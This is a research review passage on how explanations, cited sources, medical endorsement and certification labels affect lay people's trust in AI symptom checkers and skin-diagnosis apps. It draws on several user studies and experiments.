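A symptom checker can also give explanations while it is still asking questions. Tsai, You and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring and Promoting Diagnostic Transparency and Explainability in Online Symptom Checkers*, interviewed 25 users of symptom checkers and then built a checker for COVID-19. The questions confused many users, who couldn't see how their answers led to the result. Penn State's *Explanations in online symptom checkers could improve user trust* quotes one who complained that the app gave only statistics about how many people might have a condition: "I think the app should show the relations."

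The new checker gave three kinds of explanation. After each question, it gave the reason for asking. At the end, it summarised which of the user's answers had led to the recommendation. It also described a patient who had given identical answers and received the same advice. In a laboratory study with 20 people, explanations significantly improved several aspects of the user's experience, and Tsai said that users were more confident in the checker's accuracy.

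Xinning Gui, one of the researchers, said the study "proves" that suitable explanations help users make informed decisions. The study had 20 participants, a small sample for that claim, and the explanations did not make the advice more accurate.

Letting users ask the questions may help more. *Interactivity improves transparency, deepens trust in AI symptom checkers* (Swayne, 2022) describes an experiment at Penn State with 152 people and a chatbot that assessed anxiety. One version answered users' questions in a dialogue, another put its explanation on a static page, and a third gave no explanation. People rated the interactive version as more transparent and more trustworthy than the other two. Those who used it also scored higher than the static group on a five-question quiz about how the checker reached its assessment. So in this experiment, higher trust came with better understanding,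 as the information-gap theory predicts. But someone can understand how the checker works without knowing how often it is right.

### What lay users ask for

Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2021), in *AI Healthcare System Interface*, asked people what they would want from a tool that assessed their own risk of breast cancer. They interviewed three doctors, three AI specialists and 12 lay people, chosen so that equal numbers of the lay people were sceptical, open-minded and enthusiastic about such a tool. All 18 looked at two existing products and discussed what an explanation should contain.

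The lay people mostly wanted to know what a doctor would tell them: the name of the disease, how severe it was and what to do next. Some also asked how accurate the tool was, who had made it and where their photographs would go, and one asked "how big is their database". Interest in how the tool worked varied, and one sceptic said that after a cancer result "I am not going to be interested in the system process".

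Several of them also wanted the tool to deliver a worrying result with care, in tentative wording rather than a blunt "you have cancer". The doctors described doing much the same, giving bad news layer by layer and adjusting the detail to what the patient already knew and wanted to hear. Larasati and colleagues turned the interviews into 14 design guidelines and a prototype, but left testing the prototype for later. Kind wording is probably worth having for its own sake, but a gentle tone could make a result more believable without making it more likely to be true.

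In a later interview study, *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth*, several users of health apps said they didn't need to know the reasoning behind a recommendation. They cared more about whether it seemed reasonable. "If the conclusion isn't outrageous and I think it's useful, I'll do it," one said. This fits the migraine result, where a familiar diagnosis needed no explanation. But judging a recommendation by whether it seems reasonable is a poor safeguard against a wrong answer that sounds plausible.

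### What moves a trust rating

The format of an explanation can affect trust as much as its content. Rago and colleagues showed 94 members of the public cancer-risk estimates with explanations in different formats. Average trust in the explanation, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 5.41 for the one-fact-at-a-time method written as text, 5.06 for the same method drawn as a chart, and 4.82 for a SHAP chart. Only the difference between the text and the SHAP chart was statistically clear. People also felt they understood the text better. But when asked to choose the correct description of what the percentages meant from four options, they did no better with one method than with the other, and not reliably better than guessing. Everyone received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of them worked better than a percentage alone.

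The most recent experiments give little reason to expect large effects. Ventura and colleagues first showed some of their 418 participants example predictions that were very confident, very unconfident, or one of each. The kind of example made no significant difference to trust. Every participant also saw the highlighted image, so its effect is unknown. Outside medicine, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactual explanations with feature scores and with no explanation, and could not confirm the benefits earlier work had found for the standard kind of counterfactual.

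Explaining how the technology works in general may reduce trust slightly. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500 US adults in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. Of these, 384 read cards about the risks of language models, and some of them first read cards on the mechanisms behind those risks, such as the fact that the models generate text from probabilities. The researchers expected the mechanism cards to lower trust in the models for health information, but trust was only a little lower and the difference was not significant (P = .071). The cards did not make people more confident about when to use a chatbot either (P = .77).

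### Trust ratings without right and wrong answers

In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared pairs of AI responses, one of them objectively better than the other. Many chose the worse response when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. Naming sources raised trust the most, but only for factual and technical questions. The questions were not medical, but chatbots reliably give clear answers with practical detail when someone asks about a headache.

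*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) counted the wrong answers that people believed. Each group had 25 people, who each judged eight answers and earned 25 cents per correct judgement. Reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards both led people to accept more answers. The group that saw full reasoning traces accepted 64.5% (129 of 200), and 54 of those 129 were wrong. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* similarly reports that, in experiments with mole images, language-model explanations made non-experts more confident even when the model was wrong.

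The symptom-checker experiments give fair evidence that people rate a checker more highly when it answers their questions, and weaker evidence that its choice of a one-sentence explanation matters. They don't show whether explanations help people tell right diagnoses from wrong ones, and a poor checker can give the same explanation as a good one. Woodcock and colleagues showed only right diagnoses, and neither Tsai's team nor the Penn State anxiety experiment compared trust in right answers with trust in wrong ones.

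## Whether explanations help users notice a wrong diagnosis

The best reason to put explanations in a self-diagnosis tool is that they might help people catch its mistakes. The argument goes like this:

1. The explanation shows the tool's reasons for its answer.
2. The user can judge whether those reasons are good.
3. So the user will reject the answer when the reasons are bad.

For explanations to help users notice a wrong diagnosis, the reasons given for wrong answers must also be visibly worse than those given for right ones. If the reasons look equally good, a user can read them carefully and still accept a wrong diagnosis.

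### Ten right verdicts and two wrong ones

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested explanations on 623 people with no medical background. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The participants first read a tutorial on the ABCDE rule, a checklist for spotting melanoma by its asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution (change over time). Each then used an AI system to help them classify 12 photographs, half of melanomas and half of harmless moles. The researchers chose the photographs so that the system was right about ten and wrong about two for every participant, which is close to its general accuracy.

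Some participants saw only the system's diagnosis and its confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the image regions that influenced the diagnosis, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a few lines of text by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. In each group, some people judged the mole before seeing the diagnosis and others saw the diagnosis from the start.

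The researchers could compare accuracy with and without the AI only for people who judged first, because only they gave an unaided answer. Their average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI. The table shows the change in percentage points for each version, with the net effect based on ten right verdicts and two wrong ones.

| What came with the verdict | AI right | AI wrong | Net over 12 images |
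|---|---|---|---|
| Text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Confidence figure only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.7 |

Explanations did not help people catch the AI's two mistakes. On those photographs, accuracy fell by 14.6 points among people who saw only the diagnosis, and by somewhat more among people who also saw any kind of explanation. The text helped most when the AI was right, but it also did the most harm when the AI was wrong.

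The study supports this pattern more strongly than any single number in the table. Compared with the bare verdict, the text raised accuracy more when the AI was right and lowered it more when the AI was wrong, but neither difference was statistically significant on its own (P = .18 and P = .11), partly because each person saw only two wrong verdicts. The two effects together were significant (P = .03), so the text fairly clearly made people's accuracy depend more on whether the AI was right.

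Nearly all the overall improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points, so the AI mostly helped by reducing false alarms. Accuracy on melanomas rose by half a point, which could easily be chance.

### A different model wrote the reasons

The text could not show the reasons behind the image classifier's diagnosis, because a different AI, GPT-4V, wrote it. The researchers sent GPT-4V the photograph and the diagnosis and told it to explain the reason for the diagnosis to a lay person. GPT-4V did not check the diagnosis, so if the classifier called a melanoma harmless, GPT-4V was asked to explain why it was harmless. The instruction also asked for a short list of only those criteria that GPT-4V was certain about, which left no room for features that suggested a different diagnosis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may have made the text sound more confident.

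A model that explained its own answer might do better. But the set-up is realistic for photo apps, because a classifier cannot write, so a developer who wants written explanations has to get them from another model.

The heat maps did come from the classifier, so they showed more accurately what had influenced its diagnosis. People who saw them still lost 15.3 points when the classifier was wrong. Even an accurate explanation is of little use to someone who doesn't know how to interpret a red patch on the heat map at the edge of a mole.

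### Why a wrong answer can have convincing reasons

In one case the classifier labeled a dysplastic nevus, a benign mole that often looks irregular, as a melanoma. One line of the explanation read, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry is on the melanoma checklist, so a reader who had just learned the checklist had good reason to agree. A dermatologist would know that these benign moles are often lopsided too. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely contained invented features. More often they relied on real criteria that the mole only partly met or that the photograph did not show clearly.

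They also think that fluent text persuades because it takes little effort to follow. Users have to work out what the coloured area of a heat map means and compare similar photographs carefully, but a paragraph tells them how the features lead to the diagnosis. Reading that a border is irregular may also make an ambiguous border look irregular. The experiment did not test these possible reasons separately. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, Xu added that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them."

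The lay participants had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people who read text gained about 12 points more than those who saw a heat map and about 9 more than those who saw similar photographs. When the explanation was good, text had no clear advantage. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article about the study, Zewe reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The dermatologists agreed only moderately on which explanations were good, so judging them is hard for a lay user.

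People's confidence didn't help them notice a wrong diagnosis either. The AI raised it slightly, by about 1.5 points overall, and the text explanation raised it no more than the verdict alone did. But when the AI was wrong, the confidence of people who read the explanation matched their accuracy less well.

A convincing explanation is evidence for a diagnosis only if wrong diagnoses usually come with less convincing explanations. Suppose an AI gives 1,200 diagnoses and 1,000 are right. If its explanations sound convincing for 90% of the right diagnoses and 85% of the wrong ones, users will see 900 convincing explanations for right diagnoses and 170 for wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the chance that the diagnosis is right from 83% to only 84%. If the explanations sounded convincing for just 30% of the wrong diagnoses, the chance would rise to 94%.

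Explanations can help people notice an AI's mistakes when people are able to check them. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for US law schools, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. With only the AI's answer, they agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. With an explanation written by a language model, they agreed with 89.2% of the right answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones, so they still missed more than half of the mistakes. An LSAT question contains nearly everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can find the flaw in a bad explanation. Someone checking a diagnosis based on a photograph of a mole also needs to know how to interpret the photograph.

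Explanations often seem to increase agreement with the AI without helping people catch its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%).

### When persuasion pays

The obvious reply is that an accurate tool ought to be persuasive. If the effects in the mole experiment stayed the same for any AI, they would give a simple way to check how accurate is accurate enough. Let *a* be the share of verdicts that are right. The change in users' accuracy, in points, would be

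with text: 13.4 × *a* − 21.1 × (1 − *a*)

with the bare verdict: 8.6 × *a* − 14.6 × (1 − *a*)

Compared with showing the verdict alone, adding the explanatory text adds 4.8 points when the verdict is right and subtracts 6.5 points when it is wrong. These effects balance when *a*, the share of verdicts that are right, is about 57.5%. Below that, the text does worse than the verdict alone.

By then, though, both versions would leave users less accurate than they were alone. This would happen with text once the AI's accuracy fell below about 61%, and with the bare verdict below about 63%. So if all mistakes mattered equally, text would be the better choice for any tool accurate enough to be worth using. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, users' accuracy would rise by 11.7 points with text and 7.4 without it.

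But some mistakes do much more harm than others. Over the 12 photographs, the text's extra gains add up to 48 points (10 × 4.8) and its extra losses to 13 (2 × 6.5). Its advantage would disappear if each extra mistake did more than about 3.7 times as much harm as each extra right decision did good. That could easily happen if the extra mistakes were missed melanomas and the extra right decisions mostly saved people needless appointments. If the AI's errors were mostly false alarms, the text would probably still do more good than harm.

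Persuasive explanations also suit some of a tool's answers better than others. In Ramaswamy's test, ChatGPT Health rated about half of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. A persuasive paragraph attached to those answers would probably have done more harm than good, although how accurate a tool must be before persuasion helps surely differs between choosing a level of care and judging a mole.

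The 57.5% figure is a rough guide, since the effects may change with the AI's accuracy. A worse AI might make more obvious mistakes, which users would catch more easily. In the mole experiment, people tended to do better than the AI when a photograph had unusual features, and worse when the signs of disease were subtle. A better AI might make fewer but more convincing mistakes, so each would do more harm.

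The break-even point also depends on how accurate people are to begin with. These participants were already right about 70% of the time, after a tutorial. People who knew less would have more to gain from right verdicts and fewer right answers that a wrong verdict could change. The text's extra gain and extra loss are both uncertain, so the true break-even point could be well above or below 57.5%, even for this one experiment.

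### Doctors have something to check against

Doctors should benefit more from explanations because they can compare the reasons with their own knowledge. Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the skin condition in a photograph from dozens of possibilities. The doctors' first guess was right 11.5% of the time without help, and an AI that was right in about 79% of cases raised this by about 21 percentage points. The AI's diagnosis alone helped most (25.8 points) and the text explanation helped least (17.7), though the difference could be chance. Wrong diagnoses from the AI hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them.

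Xu and colleagues attribute this resilience to the doctors' expertise. That may be partly right, but the doctors started at 11.5% accuracy and had very few right answers to lose, while the lay participants started at about 70%. A better comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors. The students were about 7 percentage points more likely than the doctors to be right only on cases where the AI was right. The text did help the doctors in one way, since their confidence tracked their accuracy much better with it than with no AI (a correlation of .49 against .08).

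*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations reduced their accuracy by 9.1 points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

The most encouraging result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, in which Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those with no AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

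The study's figures give little support to the researchers' conclusion that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. Radiologists went along with a wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases when they saw the reasoning, and in 25.0% to 30.6% when they saw only the diagnosis. They did follow right diagnoses more often with the reasoning, but asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it more accurate (80% against 75%). The reasoning still showed a benefit after adjusting for GPT-4's accuracy, but the benefit was no longer significant in the cases where every version of the advice was equally right or wrong.

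A third group of radiologists saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification, much like what many symptom checkers show. When the top diagnosis was wrong, they chose it anyway in 63% to 80% of cases, and overall they were not significantly more accurate than radiologists with no AI. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five feels complete, so people stop thinking about conditions that aren't on it. The experiment included no lay users, but a person with a headache probably has fewer alternatives in mind than a radiologist.

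Explanations can also raise trust without improving accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda's group reported that explanations increased dermatologists' trust in an AI system and their confidence in their own diagnoses. Berger, Analytis and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) and found that the explanations had not made the dermatologists more accurate than the AI's advice alone had.

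### Answers with cited sources

When a tool cites its sources, people can check its answers themselves. Chanda and colleagues tested this in 2026 with CORA, a system that searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, then has a language model answer from the passages it finds. The 46 physicians first answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

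CORA's answers were right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated the question thought that at least one cited passage supported the answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. So it was reasonable to give more weight to answers that seemed well supported, but the physicians gave such answers too much weight when CORA was wrong.

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
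|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Relative self-reliance | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The overall rates, 64.3% and 64.6%, are close only because they average these very different figures. When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage can seem to support an answer because it covers the relevant disease or drug, even if it doesn't answer the question. For example, an accurate web page about tension headaches would seem to support a diagnosis of tension headache, but it can't show that a particular person has one.

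The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it in the passages. No group saw the answers without citations, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from them.

The physicians made more errors by ignoring CORA than by believing it. They kept their own wrong answer in 61 cases where CORA was right, and gave up a right answer in 17 cases where CORA was wrong. Among the cases where no passage seemed supportive, there were 75 in which the physicians and CORA differed and one of them was right. The physicians got 40 of these right, but would have got 50 if they had always taken CORA's answer.

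Lay users probably also trust answers with citations more, but they are less able to tell whether a citation supports the answer. Chanda and colleagues mention earlier research in which citations raised non-experts' trust even when the citations were random. Unlike people at home, the physicians in their study used a system that highlighted the relevant sentences and required them to rate every passage before continuing. According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), little research has directly examined whether people look for sources when they use AI advice. The exact percentages for physicians are therefore a poor guide to how the public would respond.

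Some citations are still easy for lay people to check. For example, they can open a hospital's web page and see whether it recommends calling a doctor after three days of fever. It is harder for them to tell whether that advice applies to someone with their medical history.

### Judging before seeing the answer

If a fluent explanation pulls people towards the tool's answer, it might help to have them commit to their own answer first. Zewe describes a version of this in which the tool asks for the user's guess and then uses AI to suggest other conditions to consider. Letting the AI go first is a concern because *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists shifted their judgements towards an AI's predictions whether or not the predictions were accurate, and shifted further under time pressure.

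Xu and colleagues write in their abstract that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong, for both lay people and doctors, but their detailed results are weaker. Among lay people, the share who were right only when the AI was right was on average 8.4 percentage points higher if they saw the AI first, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for age and other characteristics. The two groups' final accuracy differed by only half a percentage point. Among doctors who read text explanations, the share was 19 percentage points higher for those who saw the AI first, but the overall difference between the two orders was again not significant. The comparison is also uneven, because people who saw the AI first had to give their final answer after its verdict had disappeared.

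Having people make their own judgment before reading the text is at best a partial safeguard. In the mole experiment, the 21.1-point loss occurred among people who had already given their own answer. Many of them had been right and changed their minds after reading the text.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's has a drawback, because people tend to stick with an answer once they have given it. Berger and colleagues combined ten sets of data, with more than 41,000 decisions in medicine and other fields. When the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, people switched 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and they had been right, they kept their answer 80% of the time. Out of every 100 decisions, this works out at about 14 in which people kept a wrong answer despite correct advice, and fewer than 3 in which they gave up a right answer because of wrong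 advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses if they came early, but hardly helped once the doctors had formed a hypothesis.

Berger and colleagues propose a different use of the first answer. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen either answer decides. Across the ten datasets, this was 4.45 points more accurate than letting one person decide with the AI's advice. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. A self-diagnosis tool could similarly send disagreements to a nurse, but that would be expensive, since a second person had to decide in 22% to 49% of cases.

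The method also requires people's own judgement to be reasonably good. It did worse than explained advice only in some tests on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. Lay people choosing a level of care do better than guessing, but they are still wrong too often to break ties reliably.

Asking users only about things they can judge may be more useful. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI's two best answers did better when the AI was right and no better when it was wrong. People who answered smaller questions, without seeing the AI's answers, did not show this imbalance. Symptom checkers already work a little like this, because they ask about each symptom before giving a result. A photo app could ask whether a mole has grown or bled and use the answer in its diagnosis, since the user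 is likely to know this better than any classifier could tell from a single photograph.

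## Medical authority, endorsement and certification

Few people can tell whether an app has good reasons for calling a mole harmless. Users who can't judge an answer often judge the app's backer instead, such as a hospital whose logo is easy to see on the opening screen.

Perceived medical authority is the standing to pronounce on illness that users grant to a person, institution or tool. It differs from expertise, which is actual knowledge of medicine. People may grant authority to an unqualified person in a white coat and not to a very accurate symptom checker from an unknown developer. Authority also differs from trust. *The Medical Authority of AI* (You, Kou and colleagues, 2021) describes authority as spread across a system of hospitals, doctors, companies and technologies, whereas trust is one party's belief about another. Patients who defer to a doctor's authority believe a statement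 because a doctor made it, not because they have weighed its content.

Suppose a man's local hospital puts a symptom checker on its website, and the checker suggests that his chest pain is muscular. He trusts the result because the hospital offers the tool, so he stays at home. He may be right to trust the hospital, but he hasn't assessed the answer itself, and the hospital may have bought the software without testing it on chest pain. Deferring like this is reasonable, since he would need medical training to do anything else, but it makes his safety depend on how carefully the hospital chose the tool.

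### How users decide that an app has authority

You et al. interviewed 30 people in China, aged 20 to 55, who had used symptom checkers within the past year. Some popular apps there come from hospitals. One comes from a partnership with the Mayo Clinic, an American medical centre, and runs inside the payment app Alipay.

Several users looked first at who was behind the app. One read news articles about the developers before choosing, and said "you will naturally trust a big platform, a big company." The company was Alipay, whose size is good evidence that it can handle payments, but not that it can diagnose illness. Another user found two apps more credible because their platforms also offered online consultations with doctors, although those doctors may not have checked the symptom checkers.

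Users also cared about where the apps' data came from. One wanted the apps to disclose how many hospitals and medical records they had used. Another sensibly asked whether the apps had enough data, but had to guess the answer. Assuming that hospitals would never share their records with these companies, this user concluded that the apps had too little and doubted their accuracy.

The way an app talked to users also affected their trust, as a doctor's manner does. A man who reported snoring lost faith in one checker because it never asked how long he had had the problem. A woman with acne lost patience with another that kept asking for other symptoms when she had none. One user thought a cute, childlike tone would make a medical app untrustworthy. Failing to ask how long the snoring had lasted is some evidence of a poor checker, because a doctor would want to know. Tone is almost no guide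 to quality, since any developer can make a poor checker sound serious.

Some users did not see the apps as authoritative because nobody would be accountable for a mistake. One user explained that a hospital keeps records and takes responsibility if something goes wrong, but with an app "the developer is far away from me."

Finally, users checked whether an app's result agreed with what a doctor had told them, their own sense of their bodies, search results and other apps. One man entered similar symptoms into three apps and was ready to believe them if the diagnoses matched. A match is stronger evidence if the apps make their mistakes independently. Suppose two independent checkers each put the right diagnosis first 34% of the time, as in the 2015 test, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over ten other conditions. In 1,000 complaints, both will be right about 116 times and both will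 give the same wrong answer about 44 times, so a match is right nearly three-quarters of the time. But if both apps draw on the same medical database and always give the same answer, a match is right only 34% of the time, and the second app makes users more confident without improving accuracy. Users can rarely find out whether the apps' mistakes are independent.

The interviews show what people look for, but with only 30 participants they can't show how common each habit is. In addition, You and colleagues didn't check whether the apps that seemed authoritative were more accurate. They warn that lay users usually can't assess a checker's reliability and may risk their lives by trusting it blindly. Yet they also suggest that apps imitate doctors' established procedures to gain authority. This would be good advice for an accurate checker, but an inaccurate one could gain just as much authority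 from it, unless the better procedure also improved its diagnoses.

### The value of a doctor's recommendation

In surveys, people mostly want a doctor involved. Baldauf, Fröhlich and Endl (2020), in *Trust Me, I´m a Doctor*, asked people online about apps that would diagnose them from data such as photographs of the skin or recordings of a cough. More than half said they would use one, but mainly as part of the care they already get from a general practitioner.

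*Trust and Use of Recommendations for Health Apps Among European Residents* (Shokralla, Willemsen and colleagues, April 2026) reports a survey of 1,228 people in 33 countries about health apps of every kind. The table shows which sources of advice about apps they trusted and which they had used.

| Source of advice about apps | Trust it | Have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Health professional | 80.4% | 33.6% |
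| Pharmacist | 61.1% | 7.9% |
| Government or health authority | 59.9% | 29.2% |
| Family and friends | 41.7% | 35.3% |
| App store | 11.7% | 23.7% |
| App manufacturer | 9.2% | 8.9% |

People had used app stores for advice about twice as often as they trusted them, but had used health professionals less than half as often as they trusted them. Shokralla and colleagues suggest that professional recommendations are hard to get. They note that Australian general practitioners didn't recommend apps mainly because they didn't know which ones worked and had no trustworthy source to consult. The situation in Germany looks similar, although doctors there can prescribe approved health apps. According to slides from EuroHealthNet (2026), a European public health partnership, only 24% of 5,868 German general practitioners felt able to give competent advice on them.

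The survey has limits. Its respondents chose to take part, more than 80% had a degree, and a third lived in the Netherlands. They answered between December 2022 and February 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for health, and only 6.3% had used a diagnostic app. The project that ran the survey also exists to promote a quality framework for health apps, so it had an interest in the finding that 86.3% wanted the government to review apps or pay someone else to do it. A majority that large is hard to dismiss, but people who want reviews don't necessarily read them. Only 5.9% had ever used a library of health apps to choose one, and Britain's National Health Service has closed its own library.

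In *User Preferences for Health Applications*, presented in November 2026, Truong, Mosor and colleagues described invented health apps to representative samples of 3,444 Austrians and 2,994 Italians, varying the apps' features to measure how each affected preferences. A recommendation from a health professional rather than a friend had the largest effect of those reported (0.47 in Austria and 0.42 in Italy on the study's preference measure). Development by a university hospital raised preferences by about half as much in Austria (0.21) and made no clear difference in Italy. An AI-generated recommendation lowered preferences in both countries. Participants chose between descriptions and did not use the apps or decide whether to follow their advice.

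Users describe a doctor's endorsement as a reason to try a tool. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Generative AI Reshape Chinese Patients' Perceptions of Medical Authority?*, surveyed 607 people, mostly through the official channels of large hospitals, and then interviewed 30 of them. "With a doctor friend endorsing it, I figured it couldn't hurt to try," one said. In the survey, social influence (whether family, friends and experts think a person should use the tool) predicted trust in AI health advice more strongly than the AI's perceived capability did, with standardised coefficients of 0.205 and 0.128. Yuan and colleagues emphasise this ordering, but each coefficient has a standard error of nearly 0.04, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The survey also collected its data at a single point in time, so it can't show whether social influence came before trust.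 People who already trusted AI may have been more inclined to remember a friend recommending it.

Patients who treated a tool as an authority usually still treated their doctor as one. Yuan and colleagues also read 68 online consultations in which patients brought up AI advice. Patients asked the doctor to confirm or correct the advice in 81% of them and used it to dispute the doctor's judgement in only 7%. But doctors dismissed the AI and reasserted their own authority in 35% of the consultations.

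A tool can't easily gain the trust people place in health professionals just by resembling them. *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids* (Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial in which presenting a symptom checker in a humanlike way did not raise trust, even though people had high trust in health professionals.

A doctor's recommendation of an app is persuasive, and it deserves to be when the doctor has compared the app with others. A doctor who has only heard of the app is repeating hearsay, as a friend might, but with far more authority.

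### Adding a certificate

A certificate differs from a recommendation because the person relying on it never meets the person vouching for the tool. Almost all the evidence on certificates for health apps comes from what people say they prefer. EuroHealthNet cites a 2023 German survey in which 53% said they would use health apps only if the government certified their quality, and 33% only if a doctor prescribed them. It is unclear whether people who answer this way check for a certificate before downloading an app.

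*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to an experiment on medical tools. In the study, 302 people, representative of Switzerland by age and gender, chose one high-stakes and one low-stakes use of AI and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. For the high-stakes use, 153 chose medical diagnosis and the others chose hiring or loans. Participants then learned about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss seal, and rated the same AI systems again, assuming each had earned it.

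| | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

All four increases were statistically significant. Scharowski and colleagues reported effect sizes between 0.27 and 0.51, which would make them small to medium. Those figures divide each increase by how much the change varied from person to person. Ratings of high-stakes AI varied far more between people than the changes did, with a standard deviation of 31 points, so the 9-point rise in trust is only about 0.3 standard deviations of those ratings.

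The study's design also made an increase in trust likely. Between the two ratings, participants had to say how important each of the label's criteria was and whether they would more readily accept advice from a labelled AI. For the 71% who said they would, leaving their trust ratings unchanged would have seemed inconsistent. No group rated the systems twice without seeing a label, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the label itself.

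de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, fixed this problem by showing the label to some people and not to others. In their third and best experiment, 846 people, recruited to represent the UK population, read about invented AI systems that sorted job and university applications or recommended music and television series. Average trust in a system's competence, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.06 among people who saw a certificate for trustworthy AI and 4.27 among those who didn't, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Intention to use the system was also higher (4.04 against 3.40). The effects were about the same for job applications as for music.

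Two smaller experiments by the same team, with volunteers recruited through social media, found larger effects. In one, a plain seal raised trust in the system's competence by about 2 points, and a seal that also listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised it by about 2.6, although participants could not check whether the system met any of them.

The label also lowered trust in unlabelled systems. People who had seen a labelled system trusted the competence of an unlabelled one 0.3 points less than people who had seen no label, and were less willing to use it. A symptom checker could therefore lose users because a competitor got a certificate, even if the two were equally accurate. The experiment probably exaggerates this a little, because participants were explicitly told that the second system had not received a label, whereas people browsing an app store can easily overlook a missing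 certificate.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advice, cites work by Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) in which AI certification labels made no difference to trust. It also describes a "trust tipping point", where labels raise trust in a system that seems untrustworthy but have no further effect once it seems trustworthy enough. If that holds for health tools, a certificate would raise trust most in the checkers that users had doubted, which would be useful if their doubts were mistaken but harmful if they were justified.

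The experiments with AI labels show that a certificate can raise ratings of imaginary systems. None of them varied how accurate the AI was, so they don't show whether people follow a certified tool's right advice more often or its wrong advice less often. A label on the whole product seems unlikely to help people reject wrong advice, because it looks the same beside every answer.

### What the different marks assess

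Official checks on medical devices differ from place to place. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most moderate-risk devices if the manufacturer shows that the device is about as safe and effective, for a stated use, as one already legally on sale. The CE mark, which many products, including toys, must carry to be sold in the European Union, is the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets the relevant EU requirements. For medical devices above the lowest risk class, an independent organisation generally has to examine the manufacturer's evidence first. Neither FDA clearance nor the CE mark gives users an accuracy figure.

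The owner of a private seal decides what it covers. The Digital Trust Label has 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Security includes encrypting data in transit, and fair interaction includes not charging people different prices based on their data. The example of reliability that Scharowski and colleagues give is keeping the service running, which an app could do while misdiagnosing melanomas.

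Interviewees noticed that the label gave no accuracy figures. One wanted a criterion showing that an AI had been "99% correct" rather than 80%, and some worried that a seal without such figures could lead to blind trust. They also misread the criteria that the label did include. Only two of the 12 found that "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected. In the survey, 55% of respondents agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

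General chatbots usually have no mark of medical approval. Liu and Liu explain that regulators may treat some of a chatbot's functions as medical device software if the developer intends them for diagnosis, treatment or advice about a particular patient, though the thresholds vary between countries. A developer who markets the same chatbot for general wellness may avoid review before launch, even if people use it to decide whether to go to hospital. A notice that a chatbot is "not for diagnosis" therefore partly reflects its legal category. It doesn't show that the chatbot is bad at diagnosis or stop people from asking for one.

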